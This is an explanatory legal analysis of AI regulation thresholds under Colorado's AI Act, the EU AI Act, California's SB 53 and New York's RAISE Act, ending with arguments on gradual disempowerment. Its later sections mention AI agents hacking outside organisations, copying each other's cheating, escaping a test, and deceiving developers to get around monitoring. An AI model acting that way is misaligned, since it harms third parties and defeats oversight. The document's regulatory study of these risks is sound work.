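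The new Act removed the duty that the Justice Department had attacked, so there is much less left to challenge on equal protection grounds. However, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new Act's start. The vagueness complaint might be the easiest to redirect at the new Act, given how much "materially influence" has been disputed.

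Consumer groups think the compromise conceded too much. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups asked the attorney general to broaden the meaning of "consequential decision" and to require risk assessments before firms deploy a tool. At the October hearing, EPIC's Kara Williams argued that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The objection is fair, but the attorney general can probably do little about the missing assessments, because the legislature has just repealed that requirement and restoring it by rule would invite another lawsuit.

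### One chatbot, a landlord and a student

Suppose a landlord and a student use the same general-purpose chatbot. The landlord pastes in 60 rental applications, asks it to rank them, and considers only the top ten. The student asks which universities to apply to and when the deadlines are.

The Colorado Act excludes chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations. To qualify, a chatbot must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit that use. The student's conversation is excluded if the developer has such a policy.

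The landlord might claim the same exclusion by pointing to the developer's policy, but this argument should fail. The landlord is also "a person" and plainly intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision. The Act also preserves a deployer's liability for using a tool in ways its developer did not intend, which would make little sense if a ban in the developer's terms excluded the tool from the Act. The landlord is therefore a deployer and owes the 50 applicants below the cutoff an explanation.

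The developer probably owes the landlord no documentation, because that duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. The landlord must still describe the chatbot's role, but may be unable to find out why it ranked one applicant 11th.

The result changes if a property software firm builds a tenant-screening product on the same model, because that firm is a developer under the Act. The draft rules from August would also require some of these firms, called "midstream developers", to collect the documentation for the AI components they use and pass it on. But if the company that built the underlying model had no documentation duty, there may be little to collect.

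| Use of the chatbot | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| A large landlord rejects everyone below the tenth place without reading their files | Covered | Covered |
| The same landlord reads every file properly, but also sees the ranking | Presumed covered if the ranking matches the outcome, unless the landlord rebuts this | Not covered |
| A landlord with 200 flats rejects people without reading their files | Covered | Probably not, because the business is too small |
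| A student gets advice on universities | Not covered | Not covered |

The third row reflects a condition unrelated to the applicant. California's privacy law applies only to businesses that meet any of three conditions: they have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A landlord renting out 200 flats at $2,500 a month brings in $6 million a year, which is below the revenue threshold. The rejected applicants lose the same homes as they would if a larger landlord had rejected them, but they do not get California's protections.

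The student could also suffer a serious loss by missing a university place if the chatbot gives the wrong deadline. Both states' laws list education among the fields they cover, but no university or other organisation has used the chatbot to decide anything about the student.

Colorado regulates the student's conversation through a separate Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, it targets general-purpose chatbots offered to the public. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists duties to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, estimate users' ages, protect minors and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. These duties apply whether or not the chatbot is used for a consequential decision, but none requires it to state deadlines correctly.

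The landlord could probably avoid much of the Colorado Act by asking for a one-paragraph summary of each application, without a score or ranking. The Act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, much as the EU AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks. Yet a summary that leaves out a good reference from a previous landlord could lead the landlord to reject an applicant just as easily as a low score could.

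## High-risk uses and general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

A Colorado landlord who ranks rental applicants with an AI model is making consequential decisions. In the EU, the same ranking would usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include private renting. The rules would apply only if the software evaluated creditworthiness, which is on the list. The list also includes software that ranks job applicants, even if a manager reads every application.

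The Act combines this list of high-risk uses with separate rules for general-purpose models, and those rules depend mainly on how much computation went into training. Neither set of rules requires proof that a system significantly affected a particular person. Both also apply to suppliers, so they might cover much of what Article 22 of the GDPR misses.

### The list in Annex III

Annex III of the Act names eight areas:

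- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment;
- essential services, such as credit, life and health insurance, and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

A system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed under these areas. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not stop a system with a listed use from being high-risk. Austria's employment service won its case under Article 22 because its advisers reviewed the scores. The same argument would not exempt an employment agency's software for ranking job candidates, which the Commission gives as an example of a high-risk system.

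Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, examine the training data for possible bias, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system complies. Because these duties concern the system as a whole, a hiring vendor has to look for a small bias against older applicants even if no applicant could notice it. Colorado's legislators repealed this kind of duty.

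The size of the effect still matters for some uses, including the management of workers. The European Commission says that a decision about the terms of someone's work must reach a "threshold of significance", which excludes decisions such as assigning office space. But it also recognises that small effects can add up. Allocating tasks by a worker's behaviour or traits is on the list partly because someone who is repeatedly given less valued tasks can lose income and chances of promotion. "Lengthy or frequent" suspensions from a platform may have much the same effect as dismissal. The list includes self-employed platform workers, so it covers ride-hailing drivers whom Colorado's Act leaves out.

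An AI system used in elections is high-risk if its provider intends it to influence how people vote and voters see its output directly. The Commission considers it immaterial whether the system succeeds. A chatbot built to move ten million voters by one percentage point would therefore qualify, even though no voter could show a significant effect, but a recommender system or general chatbot that shifts votes unintentionally would not. The definition of intended purpose relies on the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents, where a company would be unlikely to disclose that it had secretly told its chatbot to favour one side.

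### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify for the exemption, it has to meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Could not be exempt |
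|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents as useful or less useful |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed assessment | Replaces the result with a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Audits past hiring using anonymised data | Evaluates the recruiters as well |
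| Prepares for an assessment | Points an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide the case |

The wording resembles an effect-based threshold, but the European Commission reads it more like a list of permitted tasks. A provider does not have to assess separately how much harm the system might do. A system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even though some risk remains, while the provider of a system that meets none cannot get an exemption by arguing that any harm would be slight.

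Under the narrower version of Colorado's material-influence test, an employer could argue that a model's score mattered much less than other factors. That argument would not be enough under the Commission's draft, which covers a model that "appreciably influences" the process.

Under the Act, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Scoring a CV would normally count as profiling because it evaluates the applicant, so a system that does this would probably be high-risk anyway. In recruitment, the exemption therefore mostly covers software that handles documents without evaluating the people in them.

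Such software can still do harm. The Commission would exempt a tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. If the tool fails to recognise a foreign degree, the applicant may not appear in any search for graduates, and the recruiters will not know they have missed anyone.

Providers decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification and penalise providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

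### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies if:

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person;
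- the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the AI Act reuses the threshold from Article 22 of the GDPR, but doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a manager read a job applicant's file carefully and also relied on a score, the applicant would have no rights under Article 22 but could still ask for an explanation under Article 86.

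Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the software's role to the applicant, but places no duty on the developer. The deployer may only have to tell the applicant that the score was low and that it affected the decision. Someone rejected by ten employers could receive ten such explanations without learning that the same model was used in every decision.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it will probably be of little use before those rules apply.

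One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not final either. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the consultation on them ran until 23 July and that adoption is planned by the end of the year.

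### Thresholds for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They bind a model's provider regardless of how customers use the model. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform competently. Because these are hard to test, the European Commission uses computation as a guide. Its AI Act help desk gives the amounts of computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

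| Computation used in training | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ operations | Not a general-purpose model | None as the provider of a model |
| Over 10²³, if it generates language, or images or video from text | General-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Over 10²⁵ | General-purpose model presumed to have systemic risk | The duties above, and also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft and attack |

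A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the upper threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ and be above it.

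Neither compute threshold is absolute. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and one below that may be general enough. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may present evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally do not count as such evidence, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still has.

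Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. A provider could therefore keep improving an old model and sell the result under a new name without having to comply before August 2027.

### Harm to society as a whole

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in four parts:

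1. The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact is due to the models' reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
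4. It can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products built on it.

This is much closer to a threshold for populations than anything in Article 22. It lets a regulator consider *n* × *e*, the total effect on everyone, without first finding one person for whom *e* exceeds *T*. The Act does not specify a number for how large the total must be.

The first part may exclude a lot of diffuse harm. Misleading answers about pensions are not specific to the most advanced models, and weaker models would probably give more of them. A provider could reasonably argue that the risk comes from a chatbot being popular and sometimes wrong, neither of which is a high-impact capability. The counterargument is that people trust advanced models with questions they would never have asked a weaker one, so the capability contributes to the harm. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

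The duty to report serious incidents has its own effect threshold. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model. A million separate losses of £2 would probably not have to be reported.

### What providers assess under the Code of Practice

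Providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Providers that do not sign it must demonstrate compliance another way. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
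- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, but the provider decides whether any of them is a systemic risk from its model. If it decides that one is, it must evaluate the model for that risk, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and judge whether the risk is acceptable using criteria it sets itself. If it decides that none is, it can largely end its assessment of these risks.

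| Harm | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|
| A chatbot strategically manipulates a large electorate | Named: every signatory must assess it |
| A companion app gradually makes users dependent | Optional in effect: public mental health is an example |
| A model is slightly biased in millions of job applications | Optional in effect: non-discrimination is an example |
| Chatbots spread subtle falsehoods | Optional in effect: false content is an example |
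| Many employers' software rejects the same people | Not named |
| Millions of users lose a few pounds each | Not named |
| Models make what people know more uniform | Not named |

A provider could still assess the harms in the last three rows, since the examples are not exhaustive. The Code also lists hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk. But a commercial provider has little reason to add harms to its own list that are hard to measure and expensive to fix.

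The Code requires providers to make particular people responsible for the risks they identify. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the process works. This should make it harder for a large company to lose track of a known risk, but it doesn't help with risks the company never identified.

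The Code handles covert political persuasion better than any other diffuse harm. A provider has to examine what its model could do to a population, so nobody has to wait for an election or find a voter who changed sides. But the Code describes this harm as strategic distortion. Careless speech, the plausible but inaccurate output that worries Wachter and colleagues, involves no strategy, so it falls under the optional part.

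### An assistant that ranks job applicants

A developer might sell a general-purpose assistant for writing, research and "whatever your business needs", and an employer might ask it to pick the best 20 of 200 CVs. The developer had no particular purpose in mind, which might suggest that the assistant cannot be a high-risk system.

The European Commission takes nearly the opposite view in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The assistant would then be high-risk before any employer had used it. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

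If the developer excludes recruitment clearly and consistently, responsibility can move to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to manage risks, write technical documentation and assess conformity for a system it did not build. It is not certain that pasting CVs into an assistant counts as changing its intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

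| Situation | Who probably has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|
| The developer promotes the assistant for any business task and excludes nothing | The developer |
| The developer bans recruitment in its terms but shows CV screening in an advertisement | The developer |
| The developer excludes recruitment everywhere, and an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants | The employer |
| A software firm builds a hiring product on the developer's model | The software firm |
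| A job seeker uses the assistant to improve a CV | Nobody, because this is not a high-risk use |

In the third case, the original developer would normally have to cooperate with the new provider and supply information. But under Article 25, a developer does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same exclusion therefore leaves the employer with the duties but without its best source of help. Few employers could test a large model for bias themselves, and many will not realise that they have become providers.

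The result in the fourth case is better. The software firm knows what its product is for, and the model's developer must tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. This duty applies to general-purpose models of any size, except some open-source ones.

None of this makes the employer the provider of the underlying model. The European Commission expects someone who modifies a model to become its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, far more than an employer would use to adapt the model to its own past hires.

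If ten employers use the assistant in this way, each may be the provider of a separate high-risk system. Each has to examine its own process, but nobody has to count the people rejected by all ten.

### Agents under the Act

The European Commission's help desk says AI agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems can both apply to it. A model's autonomy and access to tools can also be decisive when the Commission considers whether the model has systemic risk. The help desk calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

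Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission will assess linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines expressly include agents. For example, an employer's agent might extract qualifications from CVs, compare them with the vacancy, and email the best candidates to arrange interviews. The extraction and the scheduling might each be exempt as separate tools, but not as parts of this agent.

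This avoids a difficulty in Article 22 of the GDPR, where a court has to decide whether an agent's run is one decision or many. A provider cannot escape the Act by splitting a listed use into steps that look harmless. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice had to interpret "decision" broadly to prevent a similar way around Article 22.

The approach works only if the steps share a high-risk purpose. An agent that clears a landlord's inbox has no such purpose, so its use is not high-risk, even if it loses a tenant's repair request and the consequences are serious. Agents that break into other organisations' systems or copy each other's cheating mostly do so during ordinary tasks. The rules on systemic risk are more relevant to those harms because they concern what the model can do rather than what it was bought for.

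### Is computation a good stand-in for risk?

One criticism of the 10²⁵ threshold is that it will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The newer model would fall below the threshold despite being just as dangerous.

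Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's output. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate this training data toward the small model's total, unless the data is publicly accessible, but it does not count the computation used to train the larger model. The small model may therefore inherit abilities that its total does not reflect. The total also excludes what happens after training. A model that works on a problem for hours with a web browser and a code editor can do much more than the same model answering immediately.

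The more basic problem for diffuse harm is that training computation doesn't measure how many people use a model. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations and used by a few hundred chemists is presumed to have systemic risk, while one trained with 10²⁴ operations that answers 20 million people's questions about their pensions is not.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it can be applied early, because developers plan their computation in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate it before a large training run begins. Tests of the finished model come later, and evidence of harm comes later still. A number is also harder to argue about than a phrase such as "similarly significant".

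The threshold is also only a presumption, and the Commission has to adjust it as technology develops. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of registered users, and a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact through its reach. The pension model might qualify on that basis.

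These replies are fairly convincing for dangerous capabilities. Help with building a weapon matters even if only one person gets it, and large models are a sensible place to start looking. The replies are less convincing for diffuse harm, because the presumption doesn't cover smaller models that could cause it. The Commission has to notice such a model, gather evidence of its impact and choose to designate it. Even then, the provider would only have to assess the four named risks and any others it considered systemic, which might not include bad advice about pensions.

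### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

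The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, which covered safety, security and copyright, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30, roughly one for each member of the evaluation unit.

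The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. The channel for these firms could help address upstream harm. For example, a hiring vendor can report a bias it finds in every version of a model, which a rejected applicant would not know about.

The Commission took a sharper tone after the incidents involving AI agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

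The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission considers that internal use can count as putting a model on the market, for example if it "affects the rights of natural persons in the Union". On that basis, a break-in that exposed European customers' data would bring the model within the rules, while one that only involved running commands on a company's server might not.

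The Commission may not need that argument for every incident. It regards models from the same training run as a single model, so if the company had already sold one of them in the EU, its duties as a provider would already apply to the model in the test.

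## Catastrophic-harm thresholds in California and New York

California and New York require the largest AI developers to plan for catastrophes, which both states define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The EU's rules on systemic risk do not specify how much harm a model must be able to do. The state duties apply directly to the developer, whoever later uses the model. They do not help a rejected tenant or job applicant, because no decision about one person could cause harm on that scale.

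### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations, using the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

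Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation.

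A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's model would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people would die or be seriously hurt, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

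Harm counts only if it has a cause on the Act's list. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not count, because they did not arise from one incident and bad advice is not on the list. The Act also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value.

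The duty to report critical safety incidents has a lower threshold. A developer must report even a single injury if it results from loss of control over a model or theft of its weights. Even without an injury, the developer must report if a model deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by AI agents that Anthropic reported would probably qualify only as this kind of deception, if at all.

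### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced most of its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), copy California's almost word for word, including the compute and revenue tests, the single-incident requirement and the list of causes.

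The main differences are in the reporting and enforcement provisions that the amendment sets out in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
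| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with details of major owners, and renewed every two years |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, and large developers pay its running costs. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the RAISE Act.

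The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

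### Could federal law override them?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 says it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's 2025 executive order opposes state AI laws but cannot repeal them.

Members of Congress made several proposals in 2026:

- In June, two members of the House, one from each party, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
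- In July, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

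None of these had become law when New York began registering developers in November, so California's Act remains in force and New York's is due to take effect on schedule. The FRONTIER Act would probably keep the focus on catastrophes. A federal duty of care might cover smaller harms, depending on how Congress defined it.

### What "single incident" does

Suppose an AI agent, working without supervision, breaks into a payment network and causes $1.1 billion of damage. In the same year, thousands of unrelated criminals use the same model to write convincing messages, and commit 1.1 million frauds of $1,000 each. The frauds cost

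1,100,000 × $1,000 = $1.1 billion,

exactly as much as the attack, but only the attack meets the definition. If *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ are the losses from separate incidents, both states ask whether the largest *d* exceeds $1 billion, and the sum is irrelevant. The largest fraud cost $1,000, so it falls short by a factor of a million.

The frauds would not meet the threshold even without the single-incident rule. Theft counts as a listed cause only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in these cases criminals chose the victims and sent the messages. As the table shows, changing either condition changes the result.

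| What happens | Single incident? | Listed cause? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent causes $1.1 billion of damage to one payment network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent takes $1,000 from each of 1.1 million accounts in one break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent defrauds 1.1 million people one after another for a year | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Criminals direct the model step by step through a $1.1 billion hack | Yes | Probably not, because humans oversee it | Probably not |
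| Unrelated criminals commit 1.1 million frauds with the model's help | No | No | No |

In the break-in to 1.1 million accounts, each customer loses $1,000. That may not be a significant effect on any of them, but California and New York add the losses together, which Article 22 of the GDPR cannot do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act can therefore cover a diffuse harm, as long as one incident connects all the losses. In the cases about drivers and shadow bans, courts could similarly count a total if one measure had caused it.

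Neither state defines "incident", so it is unclear whether the year-long fraud by one agent counts as one. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier version of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a year of fraud by one agent is surely a course of conduct. Legislators dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct", while also lowering the number of victims from 100 to 50. A court might infer that they meant to exclude long campaigns. But courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, a requirement that New York's law lacks.

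Even the earlier wording would not have covered the unrelated criminals, because they use the same model without being part of a common scheme. The developer might well see the pattern in its own records, but it would not have to treat it as a catastrophic risk.

### Likelihood and severity

The states' definition quantifies the severity of a harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A full risk threshold needs numbers for both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and a risk threshold limits that combination. For instance, a developer might have to ensure that its model does not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

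Other industries use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Likelihood changes the comparison between the attack and the frauds. If the attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, its expected cost is

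0.01 × $1.1 billion = $11 million a year.

If the frauds are certain to happen, their expected cost is $1.1 billion a year, a hundred times as much. A regulator could reflect this by limiting frequency as well as size. Let *f* be the number of incidents a year that a model contributes to, and *S* the loss from each. With an invented limit of $1 million a year, the rule would be

*f* × *S* ≤ $1 million.

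That limit allows a $1 billion loss once in a thousand years, or a thousand frauds of $1,000 every year. The 1.1 million frauds cause 1,100 times the allowed loss.

There are reasons to worry more about the attack than this sum alone would justify. If a payment network stops working, it can bring down businesses that the attackers never touched, and the true loss could be far above the estimate. By contrast, banks know roughly how much fraud to expect and can reimburse some of it. These are reasons to give large losses extra weight, but not to ignore small ones.

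### Why the estimates are hard

Koessler and her co-authors favour risk thresholds in principle but do not think companies can yet rely on them, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Likelihoods are usually estimated from historical data, models and expert judgement, and the historical record of AI catastrophes is very short. If the chance of a catastrophe were 60 per cent a year, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of three years passing without one (0.4³ = 0.064). Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out very little, even on the doubtful assumption that each year's models are equally dangerous.

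Aircraft engineers can measure how often parts fail and combine the results. It is much harder to measure how many people want to build a weapon, how many would fail without a model's help, and how many would succeed with it. A company that has to stay below a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. And someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

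Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use training computation as a first filter, rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, and use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act work much like this. They use 10²⁶ training operations as the filter and require large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But neither law specifies how much risk is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators to have the most legitimacy to make that choice.

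### Catastrophe without an incident

Some researchers argue that AI could do catastrophic harm gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two versions of this argument, one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system, with an "accumulative" one. Her argument runs as follows:

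1. AI causes many disruptions that a society can survive, such as cyberattacks, manipulation, intrusive surveillance and lost jobs.
2. The disruptions reinforce each other and weaken the institutions that would normally help the society recover.
3. A shock that the society could once have absorbed then causes its collapse.

Suppose a society can survive a shock of up to size 100, and each of 60 disruptions lowers that limit by 1. The limit is then 40, so a shock of 50, which the society could have survived at the start, would now be fatal. If a frontier model caused that shock through a cyberattack, the shock might count as a single incident under both states' laws, but the 60 disruptions that made it fatal would not count.

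Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that might never include such a shock:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI takes over more of these roles, and competition pushes reluctant firms and governments to follow the others.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them, so wages, votes and consumer choices lose influence.
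4. The changes reinforce each other. A company that needs few workers, for example, can use its wealth to lobby for laws that protect workers less.
5. People may permanently lose control over their future, although no AI system ever seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through existing trends and incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI. No version of the single-incident rule would cover it. Every system might do what its owner asked, so no model would have committed a crime or evaded control, and lost wages probably don't count as a loss of property.

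### Objections and replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises how both accounts explain the mechanism, because they assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption, since people who lose their jobs will still have votes for some time and may use them to slow AI progress. The likely reply is that a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and that voters have to act before their votes lose influence. This reply shows that people could still lose power, but not that voters will fail to prevent it.

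*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out step by step how an economy dominated by AI could cause harm, which makes the causes easier to judge. In this pathway, capable systems come into wide use, displace people from paid work, and leave them unable to afford basic needs. Economists can study whether AI displaces workers, but whether those workers end up destitute depends on taxes and welfare, so the last step is a prediction about politics as much as about technology.

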